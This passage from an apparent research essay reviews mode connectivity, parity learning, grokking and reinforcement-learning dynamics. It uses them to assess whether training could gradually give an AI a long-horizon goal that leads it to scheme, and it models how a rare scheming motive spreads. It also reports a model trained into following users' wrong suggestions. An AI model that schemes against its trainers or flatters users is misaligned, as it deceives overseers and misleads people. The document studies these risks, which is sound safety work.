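In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured barriers between small GPT-2 language models with about 30 million weights each. They trained pairs of models independently on each of five collections of text, matched their neurons and other interchangeable parts, and compared the barriers along a straight line and along a path with one bend. They did this with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay, and with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix.

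| Optimizer for both models | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Most of the barrier on the straight line came from the choice of path. The small rise that remains is an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier, since a path with more bends might have a smaller rise.

Zhang and colleagues also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, this time with about 50 million weights. The two optimizers produce weights that differ noticeably in stable rank, which is higher when a weight matrix spreads its strength more evenly over many directions. The stable rank was 61 at the AdamW end and 140 at the Muon end, and it rose at every measured point in between. The loss was 3.51 at one end and 3.48 at the other, and never exceeded 3.55 at the measured points. The stable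 rank therefore more than doubled through intermediates that all worked about equally well. The step-by-step story about goal horizons requires intermediates of this kind, but it also requires each to be slightly better than the one before, and these intermediates did not improve at every step.

In tiny networks, different optimizers can reach solutions separated by a barrier that every path between them must cross. Zhang and colleagues constructed a task for a network with two neurons in which every input $x$ comes with its opposite $-x$, and both require an answer other than 0. Each neuron can respond to only one input of a pair, so the two neurons must split every pair between them. To switch from one input to the other, a neuron must pass through a state in which it responds to neither, and the network then outputs 0 for at least one of them. In their example, AdamW and Muon tend to produce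 different splits, and any path between the two solutions reaches a loss of at least 0.5. A third neuron could respond to the uncovered input during the switch, much as $w$ did in the three-weight model. In very wide networks, all zero-loss solutions belong to one connected region, whichever optimizer found them.

Most of the earlier evidence came from image classifiers. Yao and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. They trained two copies of each model independently and tried to move the weights of one copy to those of the other while keeping the loss low. At each step, they moved some layers a short way towards the destination, rescaled the weights because averaging the two sets makes them smaller, and trained the model until its loss was low again. Moving all the layers at once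 failed, so they moved them in the order that data flows through the network. The loss stayed low for both models, although several layers ended near their destination rather than at it. They tested only one pair of each model, so the result shows that such low-loss paths can exist but not how common they are.

Other architectures give similar results. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) studied models that divide their work among several subnetworks. After matching subnetworks across models, they found straight low-loss paths between the models. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard found that networks that solve physics equations have loss landscapes much like those of image classifiers, smooth and bowl-shaped near the solution.

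### Networks that solve a task in different ways

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights often produce models that work in much the same way. Models with different goals might work differently even if they earn the same reward, so it matters whether low-loss paths also connect networks that solve a task by different methods.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained some image classifiers on photographs with an added box whose position gave away the correct class, and others on photographs without boxes. The first kind learned to use the box, while the second learned to recognise the object. Both did well on images with boxes. The straight line between the two kinds crossed a barrier, even after matching, but a simple curve between them did not. Along the curve, the network switched from one method to the other.

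Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight line between two networks after matching, the networks must use different methods. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer. The converse can fail, because a straight low-loss line can sometimes connect networks that use different methods of similar complexity.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern without planting a shortcut. They compared copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer. On specially designed test sentences, they fell into two groups. One tended to answer yes whenever the sentences shared the same words,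 so it might label "a cat scared a dog" as following from "a dog scared a cat". The other relied more on sentence structure. Loss stayed low along straight lines between models in the same group, but lines between the groups crossed a barrier of higher loss. Starting from the same pretrained weights is therefore not always enough for two trained models to be connected by a straight line of low loss.

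Juneja and colleagues also followed copies of BERT as they trained on another task, recognising paraphrases. Copies near the border between the groups sometimes drifted towards the group that generalised better, while those near the centre of the weaker group became more firmly part of it. They conclude that the groups occupy separate basins that trap training. The barriers alone don't establish this, since a curved path might avoid them, as one did for the networks that used the box. The movement during training is better evidence, although longer runs might have ended differently.

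The coin collector's two possible goals, with and without a time limit, may be a similar case, because they can produce the same behaviour in training. If a network stores its time limit as a continuous quantity, models with slightly different horizons may use the same method and have a straight low-loss line between them. If planning without a time limit uses different circuits, the straight line probably crosses a barrier, but a curved path may still avoid it. The classifiers in these experiments had no goals about the future, so they cannot show which is more likely.

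### Why training may not follow the path

Researchers who search for a low-loss path already know both of its ends, and they either bend a line between them or step from one towards the other. Training uses only the current weights and the local slope. The choice of optimizer matters even when the destination is known. When Yao and colleagues used plain SGD instead of Adam to reduce the loss after each step, their walks no longer stayed at low loss.

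A path on which the loss never rises can also include long stretches along which SGD cannot move, because SGD stops wherever the loss on every sample is flat. In the three-weight model, it therefore never follows the path that connects the two solutions without raising the loss. It also would not rebuild a layer neuron by neuron, since no step of that procedure changes any output.

Nguyen, who proved one of the theorems, warned that saddles can delay gradient descent even if all the good solutions are connected, and that it may never reach them from a bad starting point. Venturi and colleagues, who proved another, wrote that their work does not establish how well gradient descent performs in networks without traps.

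In one of the experiments with boxes, Lubana and colleagues took a network that had trained on images of which 60% had a box, and trained it further on 2,500 images without boxes, at a moderate learning rate. It then classified 75.7% of new images without boxes correctly, but when they added boxes in random positions, accuracy fell to 23.6%. When they kept the original box and swapped the picture for one of a different class, in 83.4% of cases the network still predicted the class that the box indicated. It had learned to recognise objects but still relied on the box when there was one, because the new images had no boxes and so did not train it to stop.

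In other experiments, a large learning rate did remove the reliance on the box, though Lubana and colleagues warn that large learning rates can also damage useful features from earlier training. They got a better result by adding terms to the loss that pushed the network to the far side of a barrier and made it respond similarly to images with and without boxes. Accuracy with randomly placed boxes rose to 73.4%, and the network followed the original box only 8.8% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. So gradient training could produce a network that ignored the box, although ordinary training on clean images did not.

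*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* describes a more extreme case, in which gradient descent fails on tree tensor networks even though there are no traps. These networks combine their inputs in small groups, then combine the results, and so on up a tree. If such a network can represent the target, every imperfect setting of its weights has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Yet gradient descent cannot efficiently learn parity, the odd-or-even task from Dong's experiment, if it has to discover which digits count. With 30 digits, there are about a billion ways to select the ones that count. Any two selections give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so an average over the data contains very little information about which selection is right.

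The paper suggests that very flat saddles cause the difficulty. Suppose all $n$ digits count and the network has reached a state $\theta_0$ in which it treats odd and even as equally likely. Near that state, the loss satisfies

$$L(\theta)\;\ge\;L(\theta_0)-C\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^{\,n/2+1},$$

where $C$ is a constant that may depend on $n$. If the weights move a distance of 0.1, and the bound still applies that far out, the loss can fall by at most $10^{-9}\,C$ with 16 digits and $10^{-17}\,C$ with 32. A downhill path exists, but its first part is almost perfectly level. Getting only some of the digits right does not help to predict the answer, so many parts of the network have to change together before the loss falls noticeably.

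The hardness result for parity rests on a theorem by Michael Kearns about learners that see only approximate averages over the data. The theorem requires no unproven assumption about computing time, so it does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a standard logic problem. OpenAI's AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many hardness results for other problems had assumed the conjecture and can no longer rely on it. Kearns's theorem applies directly to gradients computed over all the data, and later work extended it to SGD under limits on batch size and numerical precision. Parity is easy for other methods, since a computer given enough correct examples can find the relevant digits by solving linear equations.

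Parity is a worst case. Most training tasks reward partial progress much more, and a longer goal horizon may well be easier to learn. But the example shows that a landscape without barriers is not enough to answer the objection from small steps. If a longer horizon increases reward only once it is long enough for scheming and the model also connects it to what it knows about its training, the reward near the starting point could be almost as flat as it is for parity.

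## Training experiments where partial progress earns nothing

Gradient descent cannot efficiently learn parity when the answer depends on many digits, but it can when the answer depends on only a few, even though finding only some of those digits doesn't improve the network's answers. Parity problems with few relevant digits are therefore a good way to study the objection from small steps in real training runs.

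### Parity with a few relevant digits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks $n$ random digits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and trained them to output the product of $k$ of them. This product shows whether the number of $-1$s among those $k$ digits is even or odd. The networks had to learn which digits counted. Suppose three of 30 digits count. As in Dong's experiment, a network that multiplies only two of those three does no better than a coin toss. A network that multiplies the wrong three digits does no better either, and 4,059 of the 4,060 possible sets of three are wrong.

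All 15 of the main network designs tested could learn the task with up to 30 digits, of which two to four affected the answer. At a suitable learning rate, at least 5 of 25 attempts succeeded within 100,000 steps. For most designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%.

The networks could do this because weights can favour some digits slightly without selecting them. Take a single neuron that adds five digits, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training rewards the neuron when its output agrees with the product of the first two digits. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient raises each of the first two weights with a strength of 0.1875 and lowers each of the other three with a strength of 0.0625. The gradient therefore identifies the relevant digits, even though one such neuron cannot compute their product.

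This signal weakens quickly as the problem grows. Its size is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or 0.006 with $n = 30$ digits of which $k = 4$ count. Distinguishing it from sampling noise takes around $n^{k-1}$ samples, here 27,000. So parity's plateau is perfectly flat across the possible selections of digits but has a very slight slope in the space of weights.

### Steady progress behind a flat score

Barak and colleagues ran a million attempts and saw none finish very early, as a few would have if gradient noise were moving the weights at random until they happened to pick out the right digits. Attempts with the same starting weights took similar times even when they trained on different samples. Widening the network, which would give a random search more chances, soon stopped helping. By contrast, a population that tunnels through a fitness valley can cross at any moment, and doubling the population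 halves the wait.

A simplified network shows what happens instead. It divides the digits into $k$ groups, each with one relevant digit, computes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. The slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other groups' relevant weights. If there are three groups and all the weights start at 1, each relevant weight $w$ grows according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

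while the average gradient leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged. With 10,000 digits in each group, the irrelevant digits drown out the relevant one until $w$ is around 100. This gives the following progress:

| Time $t$ | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0002% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.03% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, and faster as they get larger, but nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes in the last 10% of the time. Barak and colleagues likewise found that in ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight kept growing while loss and accuracy were flat. This measure also distinguished real learning from training on random labels.

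A flat score is therefore weak evidence that the gradient is zero. At the halfway point in the table, a test would need about 60 billion questions for its sampling error to be as small as the improvement. If a longer horizon raised the coin collector's reward by a similarly tiny amount, training could in principle reinforce the longer horizon long before any evaluation detected the change.

### Staircases and leaps

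Learning is much faster if some partial answers improve the score. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared two targets that depend on the same four digits out of $n$:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

The first target is a staircase. A network that has found only $z_1$ can already predict part of the answer. Once its weights favour $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ is almost as easy to learn as a single digit, so the network finds $z_2$ next, and so on. The second target has only the staircase's last term, so the network has to find all four digits together.

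Leap complexity measures this difference. Add the terms of the target one at a time, in the best possible order, and count how many new digits each term introduces. The leap $L$ is the largest of these counts, which is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of SGD steps grows as

$$n^{\max(L-1,\,1)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, if each step uses one new sample. With 100 digits and all constants ignored, the staircase takes about 100 steps and the single product takes a million.

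A single intermediate term can remove most of the difficulty. The product of six digits takes about $n^5$ steps to learn on its own, but only about $n^2$ if the target also contains the product of the first three. With 100 digits, that reduces training from about 10 billion steps to about 10,000.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain targets with normally distributed inputs. The proof also requires a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, with bounded weights. In a simulation without these restrictions, they used 100 digits and a target whose four terms introduced one, four, four and five new digits. The network learned the terms in that order, after about $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps, with a plateau before each improvement.

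An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), removed stairs from the four-digit staircase. SGD left the plateau after about $n^2$ samples when one stair was missing and after about $n^{2.7}$ when two were missing. (The later conjecture gives exponents of 1 and 2 for these targets, but it leaves out constants and logarithms, which can matter a lot at moderate $n$.) In idealised equations for an infinite number of digits, training never left the plateau. A real network's starting weights on the relevant digits are around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which the gradient can amplify, but in the infinite limit these weights are zero.

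The size of a leap resembles the width of a fitness valley. Each extra mutation multiplies a population's waiting time by a large factor, and each extra digit in a leap multiplies the training time by about $n$. In both cases, a useful intermediate replaces one very long wait with much shorter ones. But the comparison is loose. The states before a leap are no worse than the starting point, so there is no valley depth to compare. The size of a leap is also measured in input digits, not in changes to the neural network, which can adjust its weights on all the digits in a single step. The factor $n$ comes from the number of digits that might be relevant, so the delay is more like a population's search through a large neutral network of genotypes than its wait for a second mutation in a dwindling lineage.

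### Two explanations of grokking

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. OpenAI researchers reported it in 2022 in a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Barak and colleagues also saw it when they trained networks on a small fixed set of parity examples. Grokking is relevant to the objection from small steps because changing a network that already gets every training example right seems to bring no gain.

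In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner argue that a barrier traps the network until gradient noise carries it across. They built such a trap in a three-layer linear network with 170 weights that had to learn two features of its data. Training also penalised large weights. A feature's strength $\lambda$ is the product of contributions from all three layers, so the penalty on it is proportional to $\lambda^{2/3}$, which rises steeply from zero. The first hundredth of a feature's full strength gives about 2% of the possible improvement in fit, but adds nearly 5% of the full penalty. At some penalty settings, learning the whole feature therefore lowers the total loss, even though learning the first small part raises it.

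They first trained the network with a penalty strong enough to remove one or both features, then weakened the penalty and continued training. From random starting weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). When it started without one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the missing one, and the improvement came abruptly. When it started without either, it took more than 10,000 epochs. In a version with only 25 training samples, the error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, as in grokking.

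To test whether noise drove the escape, they measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the inverse of the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.991$), as the Kramers formula predicts. But the slope implied a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 they calculated for the easiest route out. They attribute the gap to the landscape's curvature in the other directions. But in the basic Kramers formula, curvature only multiplies the escape time by a constant, which would not change the slope, so the gap still needs an explanation. They kept the batch size fixed and did not measure escape times in nonlinear networks.

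Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, explain the delay without a barrier. On their account, the weight settings that fit the training examples only partly overlap with those that fit the held-out examples. Training first reaches settings that fit only the training examples, then moves through settings that still fit them until it reaches the overlap.

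Researchers trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs reached 100% around epoch 1,000, but the training loss could keep falling because it also depends on how much probability the network gives each correct answer. The loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time accuracy on the other half approached 99%.

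Tian and colleagues then changed only how they divided the data. A random split often puts 3+5 in the training half and 5+3 in the other. When they always kept such pairs together, the network did not learn to answer the held-out additions in any of ten runs. Grokking returned when they separated 40% of the pairs, but not when they separated 30%. If 3+5 and 5+3 count as one sum, the training half contains 50% of the distinct sums when all pairs are kept together, compared with about 75% in a random split. Grokking appeared once this share rose from about 65% to 68%. When they instead varied the size of a randomly chosen training set, grokking began at a share between 64% and 70%.

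These results show that the information in the training data can determine whether grokking happens. They are less direct evidence about the shape of the two regions, whose volume Tian and colleagues could not measure. The researchers found paths between independently trained networks along which the loss stayed below 0.0015. But the networks at both ends already fitted the whole dataset, so the paths don't connect a network that has memorised its training examples to one that generalises. The continuing fall in training loss is better evidence that no barrier blocked training, although the loss curve also had spikes.

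In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed tracking grokking by the growth of certain wave patterns in a network that does modular addition. But in their experiment, Tian and colleagues found weaker versions of these patterns in networks whose accuracy on new additions never improved. A change in the weights during a plateau therefore does not always mean that an improvement is coming.

The two explanations differ on the role of the training settings. In Ersoy and Wiesner's account, the wait depends exponentially on the learning rate and batch size. Tian and colleagues consider such settings secondary, and argue that they cannot cause grokking if the two regions coincide. Tian and colleagues' main experiment counts against noise-driven escape as a general explanation. It used the whole training set at every step and no weight decay, so it had neither sampling noise nor the penalty that created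 the barriers in the 170-weight network. It did use dropout, which adds a different kind of noise by randomly switching off some of the network's signals. Each explanation may still hold for the networks it was based on, and Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms.

The transformer could keep improving after it got every training answer right only because its loss still had a slope. A reward that counts only correct answers removes that slope. In GRPO, for instance, a group of eight correct rollouts has no effect on the weights.

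### Tasks that need more actions

This problem arises in practice when a model has to take many actions and gets a reward only if it completes the whole task. If each action is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a task with $H$ actions succeeds with probability $p^H$. With $p = 0.6$, that is 7.8% for five actions and 0.05% for fifteen. Nearly half of all groups of eight rollouts contain a success when the task has five actions, but only about one in 270 do when it has fifteen. In the other groups, every rollout fails, so a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them.

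*h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of tasks where partial progress earns nothing, that training directly on long tasks requires a batch size that grows exponentially with task length. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth. In this model, the gradual approach is equivalent to rewarding every correct step, so both methods provide the intermediate rewards that direct training lacks.

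Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of length by using tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning, but differed in how many actions success took. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The models had trouble finding successful sequences of actions, and it was hard to tell which actions had led to success or failure.

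Shortening the task made training more stable and improved performance on long tasks. A plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes doing this by letting the model use actions that bundle several steps together, or by dividing the task into subgoals. These methods worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Models trained on shortened tasks could also often complete longer versions without further training. This is a gain in ability rather than a change in goal, since the goal of a longer Sudoku is still to finish the puzzle. But it shows that training at one length can produce success at greater lengths that were never rewarded.

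*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on Sudokus with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells. A model with four billion weights filled at most one cell per action and earned a reward only for finishing the puzzle. One of the methods, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how promising each position is.

| Training method | 5 blanks | 10 blanks | 15 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
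| None | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO (better of two settings) | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

With 15 blanks, PPO's second model failed to learn useful estimates from the rare rewards. Zheng and colleagues expected evolution strategies to do better on long tasks. The two gradient methods add up one noisy term per action, so their sampling error grows with the number of actions, whereas an evolution strategy uses the whole result to score a single change in the weights. The lead over GRPO is modest evidence for this, since 12.5 percentage points on a test set of 32 puzzles is only four puzzles. The lead also depended on gradually reducing the size of the random changes. Without that, evolution strategies solved 42.7%, hardly more than GRPO. The comparison also doesn't isolate length the way Kim and colleagues did,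 because a Sudoku with more blanks gives the model less information.

### Rewarded skills and unrewarded goals

In all these experiments, the network learns a skill, and the training data contain information about the complete answer. Parity has a weak gradient toward the solution only because computing the correct product eventually lowers the loss. A longer goal horizon may bring no such reward even when fully developed, and if it never changes how the coin collector plays, training has no difference in behavior to reinforce.

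The parity results are more relevant if the longer horizon leads to scheming and scheming raises the reward. Suppose the extra reward is the product $hac$, where $h$ is the strength of a long-term goal, $a$ is the model's understanding of its training, and $c$ is how strongly it connects the two. The slope for $h$ is then $ac$, just as the slope for each relevant weight in the simplified parity network is the product of the others. If $a$ and $c$ are both 0.01, the slope is 0.0001 and the plateau is long, but if both are 1, the slope is 1 and there is no plateau. Hubinger's account assumes that both are close to 1, since his model already knows what its trainers want and already reasons from ends to means. Other tasks could have rewarded that knowledge and reasoning earlier, like the lower stairs of a staircase.

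However, $h$ in this calculation is the strength of a goal that is already long-term. Carlsmith's objection is about the length of the goal's horizon. Until the horizon is long enough to make scheming worthwhile, a small extension adds nothing to the reward, however large $a$ and $c$ are.

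## Selection among behaviours during reinforcement learning

A language model may have several goal horizons at once, whereas the objection from small steps assumes it has only one. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may think only about the current game in most rollouts and about next year's coins in a few. Reinforcement learning compares these rollouts and makes the better ones more likely. Although the weights follow a single path, they encode a distribution of behaviours, and training selects within it much as natural selection does within a population. Long-horizon behaviour could therefore become more common without the horizon having to lengthen in small steps.

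### Rollouts as a population

Biologists describe selection without mutation using the replicator equation. If type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of a population and has fitness $f_i$, and the average fitness is $\bar f$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

In reinforcement learning, $x_i$ can be the probability that a rollout shows behaviour $i$, and $f_i$ the average reward of such rollouts. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses equations of this kind to describe both natural selection among the strategies in a population and reinforcement learning among the actions of a single learner, treating each as a feedback loop.

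For one training method the match is exact. Suppose each behaviour has an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and its probability is $e^{\theta_i}$ divided by the sum of all such terms, a rule called softmax. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. It raises each score at the rate $f_i-\bar f$, and putting this into the softmax rule gives the replicator equation. The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the scores, and raises each one at the rate

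$$x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

The extra factor $x_i$ gives common behaviours a further advantage, because a behaviour that the model rarely tries has little effect on the average reward.

According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the replicator equation is also the limit of standard learning rules as their steps become very small. Börgers and Sarin proved this for one such rule in 1997. Like the small-mutation proofs, this limit omits details that can matter. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that replicator analyses often average out the randomness of training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) keeps some of that randomness and derives a similar equation that includes noise, for language models trained on tasks with checkable answers.

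Unlike organisms, rollouts leave no descendants. After each update, the software discards them and samples new ones from the changed weights. A successful rollout therefore influences later ones only through the weights, and because all behaviours share those weights, it can also change behaviours that it did not show.

### A threshold that a mixture can cross

In the earlier sketch, a model has a single goal horizon. Below the threshold $h^*$, slightly lengthening the horizon does not change the reward, so the slope is zero. Let $D$ be the average reward that scheming adds once the horizon is above $h^*$.

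Now suppose the model acts on a long-horizon motive in a fraction $p$ of its rollouts, and on its ten-minute goal in the rest. (A motive here is just a pattern in how the model chooses its actions. Redwood Research uses the word so loosely that a model can have the motive "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket".) If a single weight $\theta$ sets the fraction through

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

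the motive adds $pD$ to the average reward, and the slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)D.$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The motive's horizon stays the same during training, which only makes the model act on the motive more often.

However, the slope is tiny when the motive is rare:

| Share of rollouts with the motive | Slope if $D=1$ | Expected number in 1,000 rollouts | Chance of none in 1,000 |
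|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

In the last row, $p=10^{-6}$, and the slope is an average over samples that almost never contain the motive. If the software subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, a group without the motive leaves $\theta$ unchanged, because each rollout contributes a change proportional to $-p$ times its advantage and the advantages add up to zero. With 1,000 rollouts per batch, about 999 of every 1,000 batches therefore leave the motive unchanged. After 1,000 such updates, there is still a 37% chance that the model has never acted on the motive.

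A single appearance of the motive also has little effect. Suppose the motive raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The first rollout that shows it still has a 40% chance of failing, and the update may then make the motive even rarer. If the rollout succeeds and the update raises $\theta$ by 0.1, the share grows only from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million.

With unlimited samples and $D=1$, the natural gradient would raise the share from one in a million to one half in about 14 units of training time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps). The ordinary gradient would need about a million units, and the share would stay below 1% until the last 108 units.

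Another behaviour may come to earn the extra reward before the rare motive becomes common. Suppose a corrected goal, coins instead of round gold things, would earn the same extra reward and already guides 1% of rollouts. Under the ordinary gradient, it would guide half of them after roughly 100 units of time, while the one-in-a-million motive would have become only about a hundredth of a percent more common. As the average reward rises, the rare motive's advantage shrinks. In this model, the growth of scheming depends on how often the starting model already acts on any schemer's goal, whereas Carlsmith's comparison with restaurants relied on there being so many possible goals of this kind that one was likely to be nearby.

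The horizon could also vary continuously from one rollout to the next. Suppose its median is ten minutes and the threshold is three years, about 158,000 times as long. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, about one rollout in ten million exceeds the threshold. If the standard deviation is a factor of 100, about one in 200 does. In both cases, raising the median to eleven minutes makes successful rollouts slightly more common, so training would favour the longer median even though an eleven-minute horizon gets no reward. This answers the objection from small steps, provided that the horizons vary widely enough and that some change to the weights would lengthen them all together.

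A mixture can also help a model cross a fitness valley. Suppose the long-horizon motive reduces reward by a small amount $\delta$ until the model understands its training. Under the natural gradient, as in a biological population, the share $p$ of a rare harmful type halves in about $0.7/\delta$ units of time. The ordinary gradient reduces $p$ at a rate of only $p^2\delta$, so a motive at 1% takes about $100/\delta$ units to halve. The motive could survive for a long time at a low level while the model learns from other tasks what it must know for the motive to increase reward. This resembles stochastic tunnelling, which a model with a single fixed horizon cannot do. It works only if weight decay and other updates don't remove the motive first.

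All of this assumes that the motive is present at the start. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* stresses that reward can evaluate only the motives that a model's exploration reaches. Developers can extend that exploration. Because models rarely succeed in complex environments, *TrajEvolve* (2026) constructs better attempts by removing redundant steps from existing ones. This lets a model learn from attempts that it would seldom have sampled, but it would introduce a long-horizon motive only if the edited attempts expressed one.

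Pretraining is a more likely source of a long-horizon motive. Language models learn from text by and about people who plan years ahead, so the motive may be much more common than one in a million before reinforcement learning begins, though nobody has measured this. A goal that came from pretraining is probably training-game-independent, so the objection from small steps does not apply to it.

### Variation without genetic change

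In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how behaviour that varies within an organism's lifetime can guide evolution across a plateau. Their simulated organisms had 20 connections, and each gene set one connection correctly, set it wrongly or left it undecided. Only an organism with all 20 correct gained anything. If the genes fixed every connection, one combination in about a million would be useful, and the rest would form a plateau of equal fitness.

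A partly correct set of connections was worthless, but each organism could try up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections, and it left more offspring if it found the right combination early. An organism with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones had a 62% chance of finding it, and one with eleven correct and nine undecided had an 86% chance. Each additional correct gene therefore helped. In a population of 1,000, the correct genes spread and the wrong ones soon disappeared.

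In this comparison, a model's weights correspond to the genes, and the random choices in each rollout correspond to the organism's attempts. Selection favours weights that make complete success more likely, even if they don't produce it every time. In both cases, the attempts can guide selection only if some of them succeed. A single wrong gene made success impossible, and only about three of the initial 1,000 organisms had no wrong genes. If every organism had started with one, learning couldn't have guided selection until mutation or recombination produced an organism without any.

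Variation can also help a population cross a valley by protecting the harmful intermediate. Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, simulated populations of 100 cells in which the intermediate mutation lowered fitness by 5%. At every division, a cell also underwent a small random change in fitness that was not genetic and lasted for a set number of divisions. When these changes lasted long enough, populations crossed the valley faster. The harmful mutation sometimes arose in an unusually fit cell, whose descendants kept enough of its advantage to take over the population. Changes that lasted only one to ten generations made no difference at the standard settings. (If their duration varied at random, an average of a few generations was enough, probably because some lasted much longer.)

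A lucky rollout, such as a game in which the coins lie close together, corresponds to a change that disappears immediately. It can favour whatever motive the model had in that game, but the next game is just as likely to favour another. A lasting advantage would have to come from something the weights retain, such as a useful skill that often appears in the same rollouts as the motive.

### Traits that spread alongside reward

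Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied this kind of side effect. Let $s$ be a number that measures how strongly a rollout shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes that rollout's probability. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how a trait changes between generations. The first term is the effect of selection. If 10% of rollouts show a trait and the update makes each of them 5% more likely, the share rises to 10.5%. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same rollout, which can happen if the score measures activity inside the network. The second term is zero for traits visible in the output.

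Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion weights on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a user's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the resulting models eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Trusting the user had coincided with correct answers often enough for training to reinforce it.

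The Price equation tracked the rise closely. This match gives only limited support to a theory of training, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities after the update. The equation so far describes a change that has already happened, and does not explain why the update favoured those rollouts.

Soubki and colleagues also note that a trait cannot become more or less common if no output shows it. This would apply to a longer horizon that never affects what the coin collector writes or does. But a longer horizon that appears in the model's reasoning could spread without any benefit of its own. Suppose the model plans its route more carefully in rollouts where it also thinks about next year. It collects more coins in those rollouts, and the update strengthens both habits. Early feathers may have had this kind of side benefit, though training would stop favouring the longer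 horizon if the model learned to plan carefully without it.

### Toy models of competing motives

When several motives earn the same reward, their starting frequencies may decide which one prevails. The research group Geodesic illustrated this with the ordinary softmax gradient. Suppose two successful motives start at 2% and 1% of rollouts, and the other 97% follow an unsuccessful one. Under the replicator equation, the successful motives keep their ratio of two to one, so they account for about 66% and 33% of rollouts by the time the unsuccessful motive falls to 1%. Under the ordinary gradient, they account for about 97% and 2% at that point, because the more common motive gets larger updates.

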